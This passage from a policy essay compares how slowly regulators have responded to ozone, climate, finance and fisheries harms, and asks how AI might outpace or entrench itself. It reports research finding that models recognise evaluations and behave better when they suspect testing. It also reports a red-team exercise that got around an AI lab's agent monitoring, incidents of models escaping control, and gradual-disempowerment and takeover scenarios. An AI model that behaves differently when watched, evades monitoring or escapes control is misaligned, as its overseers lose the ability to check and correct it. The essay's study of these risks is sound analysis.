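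Models can often recognize a test without such a hint. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models tell test transcripts from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion of being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of this suspicion, it misbehaved somewhat more often, so at least some of its good behavior depended on recognizing the test.

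If a model behaves well in $n$ independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about $3/n$ of cases. After 3,000 clean trials the limit is one in a thousand, so a model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail about a thousand times daily. The limit also holds only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

Developers therefore also need to monitor models in real use, and that monitoring has gaps too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers found several ways around OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. An absence of alarms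 means little if nobody knows which areas the monitors cover. Similarly, in the CFC-11 case, the emissions outside eastern China went untraced because there were too few monitoring stations.

Fisheries law offers a partial remedy. American regulators must set catch limits below the level that scientists consider overfishing, to allow for errors in the estimate, and the margin generally grows with the uncertainty. Anthropic applied a similar principle when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out the danger. A threshold could also have several steps, as the harvest rule does, so that safeguards tighten gradually and less money depends on any single test result.

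Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies and what would trigger those actions. They could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. But a developer could protect its bond by choosing a trigger that is hard to reach, much as countries choose easy climate targets. A regulator would therefore have to set the trigger, and its inspectors would need the kind of access that METR had only because OpenAI agreed to it.

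## Speed: when the process outruns the response

A regulator can set a sensible trigger and still act too late, because the harm keeps growing while officials argue. The response lag is the time between the first credible warning of a harm and a binding measure.

For ozone, the lag runs from Molina and Rowland's warning to the Montreal Protocol. The starting point is less obvious in the other fields. For climate, it could be 1979, when the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. For finance, it could be 2005, when Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers that new financial products might make a severe crisis more likely. For antitrust, it could be 2022, when the news organization ProPublica reported on RealPage's rent software.

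| | First credible warning | First binding measure | Lag | Measurable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years | Ozone-destroying chlorine in the lower air peaked by the mid-1990s |
| **Climate** | 1979, National Academy of Sciences | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | 18 years | Somewhat lower emissions in countries with limits, but higher emissions worldwide |
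| **Fisheries (Newfoundland cod)** | 1989, scientists' corrected estimate | 1992, closure | 3 years | Small commercial fishery reopened in 2024 |
| **Finance** | 2005, Rajan | 2010, Dodd-Frank Act and Basel III rules | 5 years | Large banks held much more capital by the mid-2010s |
| **Antitrust (rent software)** | 2022, ProPublica | 2025, first state laws | 3 years | None measured yet |

Other dates would also be reasonable. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and counting from then would make the climate lag a century. The lags in the table are also somewhat short, because rules often take effect years after governments agree on them. Kyoto's limits applied only from 2008, and banks had until 2019 to meet the Basel rules in full.

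A long lag does little damage if the harm grows slowly. At the 3% annual growth assumed in the "world avoided" simulation, CFC production would have risen by about half in thirteen years. Canada closed its cod fishery only three years after scientists noticed their error, but by then most of the fish were gone.

### Growth during the lag

If a process doubles every $D$ months, then during a response lag of $L$ months it grows by a factor of

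$$2^{L/D}$$

With a lag of 18 months and a doubling time of 6, there is time for three doublings, so the process grows eightfold.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 32-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 6 months | 8-fold | 2-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 24 months | 1.7-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 60 months | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

A government that can tolerate one doubling therefore has to act within $D$ months. In all five fields, the response took more than two years.

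The formula covers only the quantity that doubles, which may not be the harm. The length of tasks that models can complete might double several times while the danger barely changes, and the danger might then jump once a model can carry out an entire cyberattack by itself.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI's pace is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is the time a human expert would need for it, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours or do every 12-hour job.

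METR (2026) calculated in January that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 since 2023, and every 89 since 2024. At those rates, it would grow about 7-fold, 18-fold or 70-fold in 18 months, so the choice of starting year makes up to a tenfold difference. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at 3.6 months in November.

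Even people who work on these measurements have trouble keeping up. On January 14, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative. By then METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

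The range was so wide partly because METR had few long tasks, and had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that it thought would take eight hours or more. The doubling time is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same.

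It is less clear whether the trend extends to other work. *How to game the METR plot* objects that the longer tasks were mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, which AI companies deliberately train for. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

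Progress could speed up if AI takes over more of the research behind it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks the company's agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have learned what to delegate. Results were also uneven across tasks, and Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models.

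METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the speed-up will continue.

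METR also ran a small randomized trial, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial is stronger evidence of cause and effect, but it covers only one well-defined task.

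A process grows more during a lag if its doubling time shortens. Over an 18-month lag, a process that doubles every 6 months grows eightfold, but if the doubling time falls to 3 months halfway through, it grows almost 23-fold. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as before. The company told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

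### How fast governments are moving

In the United States, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had a draft AI law by early June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the full House by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The draft SAFE AI Act, which three members of Congress outlined in November, would let a federal agency require developers to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which they consider its biggest problem. With a doubling time of 6 months, capabilities would grow eightfold before then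 even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow, and 32-fold if Congress took another year to pass it.

Europe moved faster. In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. The EU's AI Act came into force fifteen months later, and its duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. This lag is shorter than any in the table, partly because the EU had started drafting the law in 2021. But the law mostly requires developers to assess and document risks, and doesn't limit how fast their models improve.

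### The case that adoption is slower

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these measures track the wrong thing. A new capability affects society only after companies build it into products, people learn to use them, and organizations change how they work. Each step takes time, and better models do little to shorten the later ones.

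Their main example is electricity. Power stations opened in the early 1880s, and factory owners began by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor, which gained them little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are costly. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. (That share has surely risen since.)

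They conclude that governments have time to learn from experience. They would rather make society more resilient, for instance with better cyberdefenses, than restrict AI in response to dangers nobody has yet observed. If AI use doubles every two years, it grows only 1.7-fold during an 18-month lag, and a law like the SAFE AI Act would arrive in reasonable time.

Some recent evidence supports them. Epoch AI gave six leading models real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). If even an AI research group can't yet hand its work over to the best models, a hospital or tax office will probably take longer to do so.

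The argument is strong for harms that require wide use, such as the slow loss of human influence in Critch's production web, but much weaker for harms that need only one user. A model that can break into a power company's network is dangerous as soon as one hostile person has it, whatever the rest of the economy does.

It also fits AI developers poorly, because they have the newest models first and know best how to use them. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate. Competition might also speed up adoption elsewhere, since firms that hold back lose orders. Factory owners in 1900 had competitors too, but they had to rebuild their factories, whereas a company can start using a coding agent in an afternoon.

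AI could also help governments respond faster. In 2024 Fernando Paolo and colleagues used machine learning to detect ships in satellite radar images and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. People could never have checked that many images by hand. Language models can draft a proposed rule, sort public comments on it, or search company reports for signs of a violation.

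How much this helps depends on what takes up the time. Suppose drafting and analysis account for 6 months of an 18-month lag, and AI does them ten times as fast. The lag falls to 12.6 months, and a process that doubles every 6 months grows about 4-fold in that time instead of 8-fold. That is a worthwhile gain, but votes, negotiations and lawsuits still take the other 12 months. Companies can also use AI to write objections and legal challenges, which would slow the response again.

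### Powers granted in advance

Legislators can save time by giving officials powers before they need them. A 1932 law let the Federal Reserve lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In 2008 the Fed used that power to rescue the insurer AIG within days, without waiting for Congress.

The US government has already used existing powers on AI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. This was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). The government acted quickly because the law already existed, but an export license controls who abroad may have a model, which does little about dangers at home.

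Officials can also use such powers without explaining the rules. An executive order that same month ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. By October the administration was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system, under an unpublished framework. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered. When rules are unpublished, developers can't plan for them and the public can't check whether officials are favoring one company over another.

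Legislators can reduce this danger by requiring written reasons, quick review by a court, and an expiry date for each order. In 2010 Congress restricted the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power. The Federal Reserve can no longer design a loan program for a single failing company, and it needs the Treasury's approval for any emergency program. These limits make abuse harder, but they would also slow another rescue.

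The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt a model almost as soon as the Act became law. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes this as a power for cases of "serious and immediate danger" (her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would suit a model that helps people make weapons. A structural harm that builds up gradually might never count as immediate, which would leave it to the slower parts of the law.

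### Automatic rules and false alarms

Trading halts, automatic fishing rules and the extra requirements for very large banks all avoid the delay of deciding what to do. Regulators score these banks on features such as size and links to other banks, and any bank above a set score has to hold more capital. Under a similar rule for AI, regulators could send inspectors to any developer whose models passed a certain test, without a new vote.

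False alarms are a problem when real dangers are rare. Suppose one new model in a hundred is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it flags 9 that are dangerous and about 50 that are not. Developers would soon complain, correctly, that most alarms were false. A rule that paused all 59 models would still be worth keeping if a pause prevented the harm completely and each dangerous model would otherwise do more than about 6.5 times as much damage as a pause does.

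An alarm can also trigger a second, more careful test, which delays a safe model by a few days instead of months. This compromise is sensible for most dangers, but not when a model could do its damage in those few days.

Fast progress can also make a trigger useless. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tasks had become too easy. A law with a trigger at 40 hours would have depended on a number that nobody could measure. Legislators can avoid this by naming the danger in the law and letting an agency update the test, although this gives the agency more power and companies more reason to lobby it.

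### Treaties that can change quickly

When the Montreal Protocol's members tighten an existing limit, the change binds all of them six months after formal notice. Amendments take much longer. Governments adopted the HFC amendment in October 2016, but it did not take effect until January 2019, and the United States ratified it only in 2022.

The UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization, goes further with a procedure called tacit acceptance. Once its members adopt a change to their pollution rules, governments have at least ten months to object. The change takes effect six months after that period ends unless a third of the members object, or members with half of the world's shipping tonnage do. Governments that don't respond are counted as accepting, so a slow parliament can't delay the change for everyone.

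Even so, a process that doubles every six months grows more than sixfold in sixteen months. The procedure also begins only after members adopt the change. In October 2025 they were due to vote on a carbon price for shipping, but they postponed the decision for a year after the United States campaigned against it.

An AI treaty could let members quickly adjust numerical limits, such as a cap on training compute. Listing other controls from the start, such as limits on running models, would help because adding one later might require ratification. But a government may refuse to join if other members can tighten its obligations without its consent. The ozone treaty's members accepted that risk for certain industrial chemicals, but they would probably be more cautious about a technology that their armies use.

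### Preparing for a crisis

In a crisis, governments sometimes do in weeks what they had refused to do for years. Chatham House, a London policy institute, thinks international AI policy is stuck and will probably stay that way without a major disruption. It compared three earlier crises to see when a shock leads to lasting rules.

The 2008 financial crisis led to a coordinated international response. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks already had the staff and powers to act. In May 2017, the WannaCry malware locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day. The attack led Britain to centralize its response to cyberattacks but produced few international rules. COVID-19 killed far more people, yet governments disagreed about its origin, competed for vaccines, and later adopted a pandemic agreement whose key guidance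 is missing or non-binding.

Three cases are too few to show which of these conditions matter most. But the comparison gives a plausible reason to prepare early, because Chatham House found that crises speed up existing institutions and rarely create new ones. The opportunity also passes as attention moves on. In 2007 the law professor Elizabeth Warren proposed a federal agency to protect borrowers. Congress created one in 2010, when it was already rewriting financial rules and had her proposal to work from.

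Campaigners are trying to use AI incidents in the same way. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations argued in a letter to the Senate that the summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human control, called for binding federal standards (ARI, 2026). By October there were plenty of proposals, and *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes Democrats competing to define their party's approach. A crisis would still force them to choose among the proposals.

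Waiting for a crisis is risky because even a global one may not lead to effective rules. Chatham House cites the climate crisis, in which governments dispute who is responsible, have conflicting interests and struggle to win support for expensive measures. A slow harm may also never produce a crisis, since people who gradually lose influence to AI may never agree on a day when things went wrong.

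Rules written in a crisis can also be bad, because a government responding to a vivid danger may increase a less visible one. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany ordered its oldest nuclear reactors shut down, and it soon decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha later estimated that fossil fuels replaced most of the lost nuclear power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

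An expiry date gives legislators a chance to correct such mistakes. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the government later used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that part of the law expired in 2015, Congress had to vote again and ended the bulk collection.

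## Dependence: when those who must apply the brake need the technology

A government with the power to stop a harmful process may decide not to, because stopping would hurt the people it serves. A country depends on coal economically if closing its coal power stations would leave homes without electricity. It depends on coal politically if mining companies and their workers can defeat any politician who tries to close them, and practically if nobody there knows how to run anything else. Money can help with the first two problems, but a lost skill takes years to rebuild however much a government spends.

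### How a technology gets locked in

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because makers improve them and repairers learn to fix them. This can lead to lock-in, where past adoption makes a technology hard to abandon, even for people who would prefer an alternative. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur describes an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to choose the left, the rest follow, and paying a few to switch sides would achieve nothing.

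In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose a customer's favorite is worth 7 more to them than the other technology, and each earlier customer who chose a technology adds 2 to its value. Someone who prefers B will still choose it when A is three customers ahead, because that lead is worth only 6. When A is four ahead, the lead is worth 8, so that person chooses A, and so does everyone who comes later.

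| A's lead in customers | Chance that A takes over the market | Payment needed to make someone who prefers B choose it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none |
| 2 | 75% | none |
| 4 | 100% | just over 1 |
| 10 | 100% | just over 13 |
| 100 | 100% | just over 193 |

When competing technologies start even, one takes a four-customer lead after 16 customers on average, and chance determines which one. A small subsidy can still change the outcome at that stage, but not a hundred customers later. Arthur (1989) therefore concluded in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little to change a market that has locked in.

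*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* shows that a worse technology can win, but not that this happens often. It gives the QWERTY keyboard and VHS video as real cases. Liebowitz and Margolis disputed the keyboard example in 1990 because the evidence for a faster rival layout was thin and came partly from that layout's inventor. The model also assumes that each new customer adds as much value as the last. If the added value levels off, so does the payment needed to leave.

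### Why CFCs were easier to give up than fossil fuels

In the mid-1980s, factories made roughly a million tons of CFCs a year and sold them for less than a dollar a pound, so the market was worth about $2 billion, or around 0.01% of the world economy. Many other businesses relied on CFCs, and the industry valued the American equipment that used them at $135 billion. But owners could keep most of that equipment until it wore out, and replacement refrigerators worked just as well with a different gas.

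Oil alone sells for more than $2 trillion a year, about 2% of the world economy. Seto, Davis and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Carbon Lock-In* that fossil fuels supplied roughly 80% of the world's energy, through a system worth tens of trillions of dollars. Unruh (2000) argued in *Understanding carbon lock-in* that this system is hard to leave because its technologies and institutions developed together. For example, cars need filling stations, and fuel taxes pay for roads, which lead people to live farther from work.

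A new wind farm has to cover its full cost, while an old coal plant has to cover only its fuel and upkeep. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that replacing a coal plant early could take a carbon price of up to $100 a ton, and replacing a gasoline car more than $1,000 a ton. They also cite an estimate that the world's existing power plants would emit another 307 billion tons of carbon dioxide if each ran for 40 years, but only 98 billion if each closed after 20.

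A country can still escape dependence on a technology. Coal supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012, but the country's last coal power station closed in September 2024. A carbon tax, European pollution rules, subsidized wind farms and existing gas plants all helped. This fits Unruh's (2002) suggestion that escaping carbon lock-in may require pressure from outside the energy system.

### Organized opposition to climate policy

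Oil companies are easier to blame for the delay in limiting emissions than for the emissions themselves, since drivers would still need fuel if any one company closed. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared global warming projections that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with later temperatures, and judged 63 to 83% of them accurate. In public, the company stressed how uncertain the science was. It also belonged to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that campaigned against the Kyoto Protocol. A 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, defined victory partly as getting ordinary citizens to see climate science as uncertain.

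The sociologist Robert Brulle counted more than $2 billion spent on climate lobbying in Washington between 2000 and 2016. Fossil fuel, transport and electricity companies outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. Meng and Rode (2019) estimated how lobbying affected a 2009 bill to cap American emissions. They used share prices to identify which companies expected to gain or lose from the bill, then compared how much each had spent on lobbying. They concluded that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. This estimate is better evidence of lobbying's effect than a list of donations, though it depends on investors having judged the bill's effects correctly.

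The oil and gas industry continues to spend on federal lobbying. It spent more than $153 million in 2024, according to *Oil and gas lobbying reached $38 million in early 2025* (Jonas, 2025), and about $71 million in the first half of 2025, according to Inside Climate News. Transparency International U.S.'s *How Fossil Fuel Industry Influence Continues to Erode US Climate Policy* (2025) notes that the repeal of a federal methane emissions fee and changes to drilling permits came in areas where oil and gas groups had concentrated their lobbying. The overlap alone doesn't show that the lobbying worked, because the new administration already favored drilling.

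Climate policy therefore faced an economic obstacle and a political one. Carbon prices and cheap solar panels address the first. Rules on lobbying, political donations and misleading advertising address the second, and can target particular companies. DuPont and other producers had also organized against limits on CFCs. But DuPont could expect to profit from the replacement, whereas most oil companies had nothing comparable to sell.

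### AI companies in politics

AI companies spend less on lobbying than the oil industry, but their spending is growing quickly. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending nearly tripled to $3.5 million and OpenAI's nearly doubled to $2.2 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

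A fairer comparison with oil and gas would cover a whole industry. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would spend about half as much in a year as oil and gas companies did in 2024, though some of the spending concerns social media and other subjects.

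AI companies and their executives also fund super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million, including money from OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It favors light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts AI super PACs' total spending on the 2026 elections at $79 million.

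The campaign spending achieved little. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary. Bores lost despite about $15 million from Public First, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published a few days before the general election, reported that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in that election. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on competitive races backed losers. On election day, voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

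So far, AI companies have not captured American politics, and they disagree about what they want from it. Elections may be a poor test, though, because voters are more likely to notice a campaign about AI than a changed clause in a bill. The oil industry also had decades to build its influence and a base of workers and towns that depended on it.

Governments have their own reasons to protect AI companies. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only 4% of the economy. That figure overstates how much growth depended on this investment, since much of the equipment was imported and other investment might have taken its place. But a government that expects a crash in AI shares to damage pensions may hesitate to restrict the companies, much as governments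 hesitate to let very large banks fail.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose protection when institutions stop needing their work, and they describe how dependence on AI could grow until nobody can reverse it.

The process begins in the economy, where firms replace workers with cheaper AI. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, so employers have even fewer people to hire. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Strikes also become less effective. Even if people stay well off at first, AI-run businesses could eventually outbid them for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

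Culture changes in a similar way. Songs, customs and ideologies have always needed people to pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. That limit weakens if AI systems write much of what people read and also learn from one another's writing. In early 2023, for instance, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. News stories and transcripts about Sydney became part of models' training data, and a few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behavior in another company's model.

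Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on taxpayers and often listen to them less. Any government could end up in that position if AI companies supplied most of its revenue and AI systems did most of its policing.

A remedy in one of these areas can move the problem to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the payments replace lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it, which gives it new power over them. A government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content also gains control over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would help with that but also increase the influence of whoever shapes their opinions. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits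 on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies and countries have to evade it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found little sign that oil makes them less democratic. Retired people are another counterexample, because they do little paid work, yet politicians court their votes. Voting rights can apparently protect people who are not economically useful, at least while many other voters still work and expect to retire.

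### Counting who decides

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research institute RAND, tried to make this kind of loss measurable. Their model uses the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, and a decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any member. In a five-person committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition.

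AI can reduce people's control over such a committee in three ways:

- It can replace some of the people. If only three are left, two can decide.
- It can join them. If the committee adds four AI members, a majority is five, so the AI systems need only one person's vote when they agree. If it adds six, they need none.
- It can choose what the committee sees. The same five people vote, but only on the three options that an AI system has picked from a hundred.

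Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In the end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That would also be true of a human dictator, so the membership matters as much as the number. The third route is the hardest to detect, because the votes look normal and nobody sees the options the system left out.

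In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux argues that the end state could be permanent because AI systems would have to agree to return control, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive. He suggests watching how often people overrule an AI recommendation, although a falling rate could also mean that the recommendations have improved.

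In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) simulated institutions that pass the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with common safeguards. The simulation uses assumed rates of decline rather than measured ones, so these timelines are weak evidence about real institutions.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance, so that each loss of influence leads to the next almost unopposed. New machines have led to organized opposition before, as when English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812. The workers threatened today are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organize. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios use AI. Jedlička also expects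 Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

The votes against data centers support his view, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about such opposition. But resistance only helps if it succeeds, and the machine breakers of 1811 did not stop the machines. The writers could win because studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that kind of leverage shrinks as AI improves, so resistance is most likely to succeed early, when the harm is hardest to see. Differences between countries could help people learn from one another's mistakes, but they could also pressure cautious countries to catch up.

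### How dependent are people already?

Use of AI has spread quickly but unevenly. The US Census Bureau found that about 10% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from under 4% two years earlier. Use alone doesn't show dependence, since a firm might be able to stop with little disruption.

Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, which provided a rough test of dependence on the technology. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Some got around the block with software that hides a user's location. People adapted quickly, but programmers had been using ChatGPT for only four months, and few companies had built it into their products.

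The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to highlight such growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the system and 22.4% afterward. The study was not randomized, and the clinics also became much busier. Even with the AI's help, the doctors found growths in only 25.3% of patients, below their earlier unaided rate, so something besides lost skill had probably changed.

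AI usually helps while it is available. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomized trials and found that doctors detected growths in 44% of patients when using AI and 36% when working without it. A clinic could therefore be right to use the system even if its doctors become somewhat worse at working without it, as long as the system rarely fails.

Some skill loss is avoidable. In a study by Bastani and colleagues of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, those who practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly than those without one, but scored 17% lower on an exam they took alone. A chatbot that gave hints instead of answers largely removed this drawback.

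Shared knowledge could decline too. MIT summarizes a model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar in which people who study a problem also add to public knowledge, for instance by posting a solution online. Accurate AI advice gives them less reason to study. If public knowledge falls below a critical level, learning becomes less worthwhile and knowledge keeps falling. Activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow has declined, but that may only mean that people now find the same answers elsewhere. The danger is also smaller if AI itself adds to public knowledge.

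Companies can also come to depend on a particular supplier. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. They warned that removing these models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Small American mobile carriers have faced a similar problem. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help them remove equipment made by Huawei and ZTE, but their costs came to about $5 billion, and Congress provided the rest only in December 2024.

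Replacing a model should be easier than replacing thousands of antennas. A company that sends text to a model through a standard interface can switch within days, but one that has trained the model on its own data must repeat that work and test the result. The chairs also want to restrict Chinese models, which gives them a reason to stress how hard switching is. A company that drops a Chinese model will normally replace it with an American one, so the warning is weak evidence of how hard it would be to do without AI.

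### When going back costs more each year

Suppose a government hands a public service over to AI, and there is a 5% chance that this will eventually do $10 billion of damage. Returning the work to people would cost $1 billion at first, rising by 50% a year as trained staff leave and other agencies connect their systems to the new one. The table shows, in billions of dollars, the unlucky case in which the danger is real and the evidence builds up slowly.

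| Year | Chance of harm, on the evidence so far | Expected damage | Cost of going back | Cost of going back if some staff stay trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 20% | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
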